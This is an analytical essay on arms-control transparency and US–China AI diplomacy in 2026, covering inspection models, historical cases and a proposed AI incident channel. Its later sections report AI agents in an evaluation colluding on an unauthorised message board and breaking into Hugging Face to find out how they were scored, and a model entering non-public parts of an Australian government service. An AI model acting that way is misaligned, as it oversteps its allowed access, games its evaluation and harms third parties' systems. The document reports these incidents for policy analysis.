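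The new mechanism's first session, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. At the July meeting, many governments wanted to focus on carrying out the eight existing measures through exercises, training and regular tests of the directory. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first meetings of the mechanism's specialist groups for 7 to 11 December 2026.

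## Why secrets make openness harder to trade

Inspectors who counted a country's exploits would also learn how to use them. This is an extreme case of the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of this trade-off, and one can use it to work out how much a state can reveal before a deal becomes impossible.

### The model

Suppose two states are in a dispute. One, the arming state, can try to build a new weapon. The other, the watching state, can tolerate this, arm in response or attack. In each round, the watching state proposes how to divide what is in dispute. Arming and fighting both waste resources, so both states would gain from a deal in which the arming state gets a better offer for not building the weapon. But the arming state might accept the offer and build the weapon in secret.

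If the watching state relies only on its own satellites and spies, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right side is what the arming state expects to gain from one round of cheating, and the left side is the reward it expects to lose.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of a benefit in the next round, compared with the same benefit now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one round of arming produces the weapon | 0.2 |
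| τ | Chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| S | Surplus: what the two states together gain from having a deal | 1 |
| k | Cost of one round of arming | 0.05 |
| W | Value of the arming state's position once it has the weapon | 2.5 |
| V | Value of its position if the deal collapses before then | 0.5 |

The arming state loses its reward if the weapon works, because everyone then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and the watching state detects it. The chance of losing the reward is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). The watching state could offer a reward of at most the surplus S.

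In the example, the disputed prize is worth 1 a round, or 10 over the whole future. Without a deal, the watching state would fight rather than let the other side arm. The watching state would get 8.5, the arming state would get 0.5, and the war would destroy the remaining 1, which a deal would save.

One round of cheating brings an expected gain of −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.31. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1, or 0.18 + 0.72τ. The loss outweighs the gain once τ reaches about 18 per cent. The formula uses the gap between W and V, not their levels, so values of 6 and 4 would give the same threshold for the same surplus. If a more decisive weapon widened the gap from 2 to 4, detection would have to reach 68 per cent. For the same reason, Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since a few hidden bombs matter more when the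 other side has none.

### What happens when inspectors learn too much

If the watching state's own intelligence is too weak to detect secret arming, it needs inspectors, who will also learn things that would help it in a war. The watching state will then keep to the deal only if the deal is worth at least as much to it as a war fought with this knowledge. This leaves less to reward the arming state.

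| Watching state's value in a war | Surplus left | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 (no leak) | 1.0 | 18% |
| 8.7 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 8.9 | 0.6 | 47% |
| 9.1 | 0.4 | 83% |
| 9.2 | 0.3 | No rate is high enough |

Coe and Vaynman add another condition for deals with inspections, because the arming state could also expel the inspectors and arm openly:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

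Here A is the watching state's value in a war that begins while its inspectors have access. With the example's numbers, A can be at most 9.16, which leaves a surplus of 0.34. The first formula requires detection to be certain at that same surplus, so both conditions rule out deals beyond the same point. They match because the leak in this example helps the watching state without making war worse for the arming state. If the leak also made war worse for the arming state, the surplus would shrink less, but the limit on A would stay the same.

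More thorough inspections usually reveal more, so a state cannot choose the detection rate and the leak separately. Suppose an inspection that catches all cheating would use up 0.8 of the surplus, and weaker inspections proportionately less. A deal then works only if the detection rate is between about 34 and 66 per cent. At lower rates, the arming state would cheat because it would probably escape detection. At higher rates, too little surplus would remain to reward that state for holding back. If perfect inspection would use up the whole surplus, no detection rate works.

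Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections leaked no secrets, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon, as long as neither side could arm much in a single round of their model. A state that can see everything can respond at least as well under a deal as without one.

The model does not fit easily with the expectation that openness comes before a deal. Without a deal, the arming state stays closed, even though both sides already know that it is arming, because opening up would weaken it in a war and bring nothing in return. In the model, openness that carries this military risk comes as part of a deal, as it did in the US–Soviet missile treaties. However, Coe and Vaynman assume that states reveal whatever it helps them to reveal, with or without a treaty, which leaves room for harmless CBMs such as launch notices.

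The models also assume that each side already knows the other's aims, costs and prospects. Supporters of CBMs think doubt about aims is the main problem, and a model that leaves out this doubt cannot show whether CBMs reduce it.

### Iraq, British stores and Soviet factories

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and Iraq could both have gained from a deal in which Iraq proved that it had disarmed and the United States left it alone. They argue, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections because the visits endangered him personally. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed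 the weapons programmes was also in charge of his bodyguards.

Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places like these, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger. This is good evidence that the trade-off drove Iraqi behaviour. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which it no longer had. Coe and Vaynman also say that without the trade-off the two sides would have avoided the 2003 war. That is much less certain, because the American government was already backing coups and might not have left Saddam in power even with proof that he had disarmed.

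Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and aircraft. A battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and journalists could follow the work. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspections. Allied inspectors in defeated Germany had already shown that such inspections could work.

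Britain would not accept inspections at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was safe only while other countries did not know. France was relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany, and inspections would have shown that Britain could hardly keep that promise. Britain was therefore hiding a weakness rather than a valuable technique.

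Coe and Vaynman found little evidence in British and American records for another possible explanation, that governments chose to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. The naval treaties held back the building of large warships for more than a decade, until Germany and Japan abandoned the treaties.

The Cold War test compares the failed missile freeze of 1964 with SALT I, and the failed first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles with the successful second round. As early as 1951, the CIA noted in a report that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but give away more American secrets.

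The two rounds on intermediate-range missiles support the political explanation almost as well as they support the model. Narrower inspection rules helped, but the factories held much the same secrets as before, and a new Soviet leadership judged them less worth protecting. These leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but this does not mean that the trade-off caused 40 per cent of all failures to control arms. Three periods chosen by the researchers also cannot establish how common the problem is.

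### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The first of their two measures is distinguishability. They judge it by whether the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, is developed differently and is deployed in a recognisable way, and by how long it takes to convert a civilian version for military use.

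The second measure, integration, is high when a technology is cheap enough to spread and has many uses across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors who examine such a technology may also learn about other equipment that relies on it or is kept near it. For example, inspectors confirming that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones might also see how the firm builds its power systems, and their government could pass this information to the firm's competitors.

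Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies by these measures. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell from civilian use** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, spacecraft from 1957 to 1970. The superpowers reached agreements on both. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States reached many agreements and checked them with their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
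| **Military use hard to tell from civilian use** | 6 episodes. States reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970. The only agreement, on biological weapons, has no verification. |

Spacecraft provide some of the best evidence because they moved from the easiest category for arms control to the hardest. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what most Soviet satellites were for, and the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Armies and businesses had also come to depend on satellites for many purposes.

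Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could "create an unacceptable risk". Bad relations cannot fully explain these failures, because the same governments signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987.

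Vaynman and Volpe's sorting of technologies is open to argument. They count chemical technology as having few uses because armies used chemical weapons for only a few purposes, although they acknowledge that the civilian chemical industry reaches into much of the economy. If they had classed it by its industry, it would have fallen into the worst category for arms control, even though the chemical weapons treaty has working inspections. Chemical companies' support for that treaty, and drug companies' opposition to a biological one, would then look more important than the technology.

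Coe and Vaynman had earlier credited better satellites for SALT I, but Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on a change in Soviet rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from similar pads, but by the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in silos. Both changes probably helped, but they happened too close together for one case to separate their effects.

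### Knowledge that a rival can keep

Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry most about their armed forces and slightly less about their industries. With cyber tools, biotechnology and advanced AI, the military secret and the commercial secret may be the same thing. The argument that openness is especially difficult for these technologies has four premises:

1. Disclosure can transfer the capability itself, as it does with an exploit.
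2. The owner cannot take the knowledge back if the treaty fails or relations worsen.
3. The secret often belongs to a firm, which bears the loss while its government gets the benefit of the treaty.
4. The rivals' firms also compete in the market, so even a secret with no military value may be worth stealing.

If all four are true, states have good reason to put off such openness until they have a deal, or to refuse it altogether.

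The problem is worse than in Coe and Vaynman's model because the loss of a secret is permanent. In their model, the arming state can expel the inspectors, and the watching state then loses the advantage it gained from access. Information that foreign officers gather at a military exercise also goes out of date, because troops move, but knowledge of a manufacturing process can stay useful for as long as people buy the product.

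The model leaves out the temptation to use secrets for commercial advantage. In the model, the watching state can benefit from what it has learned only by fighting or arming, which ends the deal. But a government can pass a trade secret to its own manufacturers and go on complying with the treaty. The victim may never be able to prove the theft, so threatening to end the treaty is a poor deterrent.

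The premise about firms matters because it means that those who take the risk of opening up are not those who benefit. In the model, the state that takes the risk is also rewarded for it. Pfizer, however, admitted Russian visitors to its plants and received nothing in return. A government could compensate a firm in such a case, but the two would have to agree on the value of a secret that may not have leaked.

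Seeing a technology is only sometimes enough to copy it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that modern weapons are so complex that stolen designs are of limited use without the experience of the people who built them. Their argument applies well to jet engines but poorly to software exploits such as EternalBlue, which North Korean hackers were using within weeks of its publication. Many technologies fall between the two. For example, a competitor with a stolen microbe still has to learn how to grow it well in a large tank.

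Fear of commercial spying does not always prevent inspections either. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors under the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty to steal civilian nuclear technology. But they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack. West Germany joined the treaty. It had much to gain from reassuring the Soviet Union, and the inspections covered one fairly isolated industry.

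### A discovery that its owners will not describe

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two competing American AI companies, announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

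The US government bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had already said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries to them. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which cryptographic systems were affected.

A method for breaking cryptography is close to pure knowledge. An attacker may need a lot of computing power to use it, but does not need a factory or a rare material. Someone who understood a full description would have most of what the discoverers have. The remedy is also slow, because replacing a cryptographic standard means changing systems across the internet, while a software company can issue a patch within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

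Suppose the United States and China wanted to promise each other not to exploit such weaknesses, and began by declaring how many each knew about. Neither could check the other's number without seeing the methods, which it could then use itself. Both governments would also depend on their companies to report what they had found, as the US government did here.

The companies warned people without revealing the method, much as a state can announce a missile launch without revealing the missile's design. However, other researchers learned from the warning that there was something to find. Although the companies do not explain why they are withholding the dates, exact dates might help rivals work out which models made the discoveries and how quickly. The episode illustrates the argument about proprietary knowledge but does not test it, because the companies were addressing the public, not negotiating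 with a rival state.

### Can states avoid revealing the secret?

Many CBMs reveal no secrets. A government can announce a missile test, answer a hotline or publish its policy on cyber operations without giving away anything a competitor could use, so protecting proprietary knowledge is no excuse for refusing these measures. But the safest measures are also the least useful for writing a treaty, because negotiators cannot learn from a list of contact points how much of any capability each side has.

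Inspections that states rehearse at home, like the chemical trial inspections, are a partial exception because they produce procedures for a treaty and reveal very little to rivals. States could rehearse inspections for newer technologies too.

Another reply is that secrets of this kind do not last. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, within months of each other, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside America are doing such research too. If a rival would make the same discovery in six months, disclosing it now gives up six months of advantage, which is still a loss but a much smaller one than giving up a permanent lead.

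Limits are also less useful when a secret won't last long. By the time governments have negotiated for several years, more states and firms may have the technology, and each of them would have to join the agreement. An owner who expects to lose a secret soon may also hurry to use it. States could at least show each other designs they have already replaced. This would give away less of value, but it would also reveal less about what a state can do now.

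Better sensors might reduce the need for access. Coe and Vaynman list them, along with neutral inspectors and more open societies, as three things that should ease the trade-off. Neutral inspectors help only if neither side can infiltrate them the way the CIA did in Iraq. Vaynman (2021) warns in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that a tool that is better at monitoring a treaty is often better at spying too.

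Sensors that work from outside a country avoid this problem, because states use them with or without a treaty. Vaynman's clearest example is small commercial satellites. Anyone can buy their pictures, so a government can also use them as evidence of a violation without revealing how good its own spy satellites are.

Sensors inside the country are harder to accept, because the host needs to know exactly what they collect. Vaynman calls this "demonstrable control". A host can decide where a human inspector walks and confiscate the inspector's notes, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or check what they remember. A fixed camera is easier to control, since both sides can agree on its direction and resolution. A drone could leave its agreed route, and its owner might have to reveal how it works to prove that it would not.

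Vaynman is most pessimistic about AI as a monitoring tool. A host can hide what it knows is sensitive, but it cannot tell which harmless-looking details a rival's AI might combine into something useful. The rival could reassure the host only by exposing its own algorithms. Parts of this 2021 assessment are now out of date, especially the remarks about how easily AI systems make strange mistakes, but more capable AI makes the worry about combined details more serious.

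Satellites and other outside sensors also work best on large objects. Analysts can use them to count missile silos, but not to learn what the people inside an office building have discovered.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be highly integrated and hard to distinguish from civilian AI, like the technologies on which most agreements have failed. For such technologies, they suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have. For example, two governments could promise not to attack each other's banks by breaking their cryptography, and neither would have to describe a method for doing so. But a victim could respond only after the damage was done.

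## Artificial intelligence: proposed measures and the first US–Chinese steps

Researchers had been proposing confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI for several years before the United States and China agreed on one. The early proposals dealt mainly with military robots, and later ones with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not published any rules for using it.

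### Proposals from 2021 to 2024

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre considered how military AI could cause accidents and misreadings. An autonomous ship might do something its own navy did not expect, and the other side might think it was deliberate. They proposed an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to govern how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces. They also suggested marking these vehicles so that other crews could recognise them, keeping them out of certain areas, cooperating on testing military AI, and promising that humans would control any decision to launch nuclear weapons. The closed areas and the nuclear promise would be arms control rather than CBMs.

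An incidents agreement for autonomous vehicles would be harder to write than the one for captains. A captain can judge what keeping clear of a formation means in fog or in a narrow strait, but programmers would have to decide in advance. If they explained exactly how their vehicle reacts to a close approach, a rival could use that information to push it off course.

Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 governments endorsed it, though not China or Russia. An early version included a passage on human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States removed later the same year. The incidents agreement remains a proposal.

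The discussion moved to general-purpose models in 2023, when OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on CBMs. The proceedings, by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, describe six measures:

1. crisis hotlines
2. sharing information about incidents
3. system cards, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results
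4. watermarks and other records showing that AI made a text or image
5. joint exercises and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave
6. sharing datasets and evaluations, the tests that developers use to measure what a model can do

Private companies build most of these models, so the workshop expected companies to carry out many of the measures. In earlier CBMs, governments gave notice of their own armies' exercises and reported on their own tanks.

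The UN's disarmament research institute also continued the work Puscas began in 2022. Its 2023 paper separated the technology's own failures, such as poor safety or security, from dangers to international security, such as miscalculation and escalation. A 2024 paper looked at measures that many states could take together. That December, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, which asked governments for their views but created no CBMs.

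### What each measure would give away

The table ranks the main proposals by how much proprietary knowledge they would probably expose, starting with the least.

| Measure | What a rival could learn | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | Almost nothing beyond the message | The US and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 |
| Rules and markings for autonomous vehicles | Which vehicles are autonomous, and some of how they react | No US–Chinese agreement |
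| Watermarks and records of origin | How to detect the mark, and perhaps how to remove it | Several large companies use them, and China has required labels since September 2025 |
| System cards | Whatever abilities and test results the developer chooses to publish | Routine at the leading American companies |
| Incident sharing | How a model failed, what it could do and which safeguards it got past | Part of what the US and China have still to negotiate |
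| Joint red-teaming | How the model answers large numbers of questions, and what defeats its safeguards | Some tests between American companies and by the American and British governments |
| Shared evaluations and datasets | Test questions, scoring methods and training material | Mostly among companies and friendly governments |

The order of the measures in the table depends on their details. For example, a hotline message with a full log of what a model did would reveal more than most system cards. Joint exercises in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis require no access to a model, so they belong near the top, although the workshop grouped them with red-teaming.

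Evaluations are also awkward to share because a test works only if the developer has not trained the model on the answers. A government that hands over its best questions may therefore make them useless. Questions about dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, may also reveal which steps matter.

Companies have still managed some exchanges. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models and published the results. Each firm let the other use its models but did not share the model weights. The two compete directly, so commercial rivalry does not rule out this kind of openness. But both are American and can sue each other in the same courts. An American company would have much less protection if a Chinese rival misused its access.

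### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side. China sent officials from its science and industry ministries, but its delegation was led by a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

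The American delegation wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and raised what it called China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and described the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The two sides did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement was close to what Horowitz and Scharre had proposed, and it set a nonbinding limit on how the two states would use AI. Neither government let the other inspect anything beforehand, and nobody can inspect a command system to see who makes the decision. The statement was probably possible because it required so little of either government, since leaders already have strong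 reasons not to let software launch nuclear weapons.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" in their accounts of the summit, but that Washington presented a set of practical deals while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship.

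The trade negotiators took charge of the AI talks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai contrasts this with the Geneva round, which diplomats and science officials had run. One practical reason it gives for the change is that the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. It also predicted that these teams would steer the AI talks towards trade matters such as export controls. Under this arrangement, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks on safety.

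The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters on 20 September that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that he did not explain how the system would work.

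Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes it in three sentences, which cover a dialogue on risks and benefits, a promised further exchange "by November 2026" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is just as short. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

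### Shenzhen and the missing session

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

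| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology, September | "Super intelligence", which the White House said both sides had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Agenda | Alerts, testing before release and human authority over the technology | Risks and benefits, with no further detail in the official summary |
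| Human control, November | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomy for major military actions | AI always under human control |

The difference over the name is mostly cosmetic, although a technical agreement would need a common definition. The wording on human control matters more. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then spoke only of major actions. A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, without waiting for a sailor to approve each shot. Firing without approval would break a promise to involve humans in any decision, but probably not a promise that covered only major actions.

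"Human control" is also open to interpretation. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China defined such weapons very narrowly, covering only those that nobody could stop once they had started. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two governments have not explained how the understanding will work in practice. The understanding would limit the use of weapons if it became binding, and the two presidents reached it before there was any sign that the incident channel was working.

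It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. The governments had not announced a date for it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither Xinhua's report on the summit nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. Officials may have counted the presidents' conversation as the session, since The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's deadline as a reference to the Shenzhen meeting. They may also have held the session without announcing it, or delayed it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

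### What would count as an incident

The closest earlier measure is the 1988 US–Soviet agreement to notify each other of missile launches. Launches are easy to define, planned in advance, and impossible to hide from satellites. AI incidents, by contrast, are unplanned, a rival may never see them, and the United States and China have not defined them.

Berkowitz (2026) observed in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent has since described the channel as a way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. Under that wording, a model that escapes its developer's control would probably count. It is harder to say whether a government should report a criminal's use of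 a model, the theft of one, or a discovery like the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), which gives a more detailed Chinese view. It suggests that the two countries first agree on grades of risk and on what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report. It argues that without a record of reported cases, nobody will understand how the risks are changing.

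A channel for preventing misunderstandings and a record of cases need different information. To prevent a misunderstanding, a government can say that a private company's test has gone wrong, which computers are involved and whether the company has stopped it. To learn from the case, the other side would need to know how the model got out and which safeguards failed. A developer would be much more reluctant to reveal that, and a rival could use it to build a better model or to attack this one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes cites, thinks cooperation could begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. That would be more useful for preventing misunderstandings than for learning from cases.

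A government could also send a false alert. If both governments accept that software sometimes attacks foreign computers without orders, either could attack deliberately and report it as an accident. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries about the opposite mistake, in which a government takes a technical failure for an attack. He argues that the two countries need common criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond. These would reduce honest mistakes but would not expose a false report. To detect one, the receiving government would have to compare the alert with its own investigators' findings.

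### Staff and companies

Public statements do not reveal who will run the channel. Bessent's Treasury and Chinese trade officials negotiated it, but they are not an obvious choice to answer urgent messages about computer intrusions at any hour. The centre that already handles missile notices and some cyber messages could run the American end. China would need staff who understood the technical content and had permission to reply. The two governments could name separate diplomatic and technical contacts, as in the UN's cyber directory.

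The governments also depend on companies to report incidents. If an American model escapes, its developer will usually know first. The developer has to recognise what has happened and tell the US government, which then has to decide whether to alert China. Lim and Kok say the plan lacks private-sector involvement. A company may hesitate to report an escape because it fears lawsuits and bad publicity, or because it hopes to fix the problem quietly.

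Existing reporting rules were not written for this channel. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too slow to prevent a misunderstanding, and the report goes to the state's emergency office. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 gave operators of essential systems one hour to report a major cyber incident to the authorities. Beijing may therefore learn of incidents sooner, but the rules suit attacks on networks better than a laboratory's discovery that its own model has misbehaved.

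### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

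The channel did not exist yet, and Washington might not have used it anyway, because the victim and the developer were both American and there was no foreign government to reassure. China could still have had an interest, since Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face and an intruder could in principle tamper with files that people download.

If the agents had broken into a similar platform in China, its staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intrusions from American computers, as they might expect in an attack by American intelligence. A useful alert would have stated that a company's test had gone wrong, listed the computers' addresses and given a time by which the company would shut them down. Beijing could not have confirmed the explanation, but it could have checked whether the intrusions came from those addresses and stopped on time. The alert would not have had to reveal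 anything about the model.

Explaining why the agents did it would have been harder. The finding that they were after the scoring rules suggests that nobody ordered an attack on the platform, but it also reveals something about OpenAI's tests and how well its agents work together. In this case METR published much of that information within weeks, so secrecy may be less of an obstacle to reporting incidents than to inspecting laboratories. Speed could be the larger problem, because an explanation that arrives in August does not help a government deciding how to respond in July.

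An incident in Australia is closer to the kind the channel is meant to handle. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have much more if an American model entered its health ministry's systems in the same way.

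### Hotlines that rang unanswered

The United States and China set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, in what Washington described as an accident, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok use this case to ask how the AI channel would improve on earlier hotlines.

American officials also struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in later crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island, and American diplomats in Beijing spent hours trying to reach someone with authority. The two defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that when Americans tried the hotline to China, it rang for hours in an empty room.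 In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

The problem was how China handles crises, not the equipment. Chinese officers and diplomats generally must wait for their leaders to settle on a position before speaking to foreigners in a crisis, so they are least available in the first few hours. Beijing has also used silence to show anger. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues, some of which were meant to prevent accidents.

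Some calls did work. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Successful calls get less publicity than unanswered ones, so the public record probably makes the lines look worse than they are.

This record is more relevant to discussions during a crisis than to simple alerts, because a written notice, unlike a hotline call, can be useful even if nobody responds. China also has more reason to want to hear about an escaped American model than to discuss an American patrol near its coast. Yuyuan Tantian's article proposes deadlines and penalties, which suggests that at least some people in China want firm duties to report. The proposal is weaker evidence that China would report its own accidents promptly, because Chinese officials would again need permission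 before admitting to one.

### Copying, chips and world rules

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the first session, three American government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. In the technique at issue, known as distillation, a developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model on them.

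Distillation makes joint testing much harder to arrange. Red-teaming, like distillation, involves putting many questions to a model and recording the answers, so a Chinese team that tested an American model would have the kind of access that Washington accuses Chinese firms of abusing. The host could limit the number of questions, but the testers would then be less likely to find dangerous behaviour.

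The United States has tightened chip controls during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said after the summit that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. China objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up. It would therefore be suspicious of any proposal to follow incident reports with limits on computing power, even though computing power is what outsiders could most easily monitor.

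Even people who want to slow AI down do not want to fall behind. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world".

The two governments also disagree about where to make rules for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to govern AI. When Trump agreed to the alert system a year later, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China wants the UN to be the main channel and treats the talks with Washington as a supplement, according to its foreign ministry in Xinhua's *China is willing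 to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Unlike a treaty, a channel between the two capitals does not force either government to give up its position, which probably made it easier to accept.

### A first step, or only a telephone line

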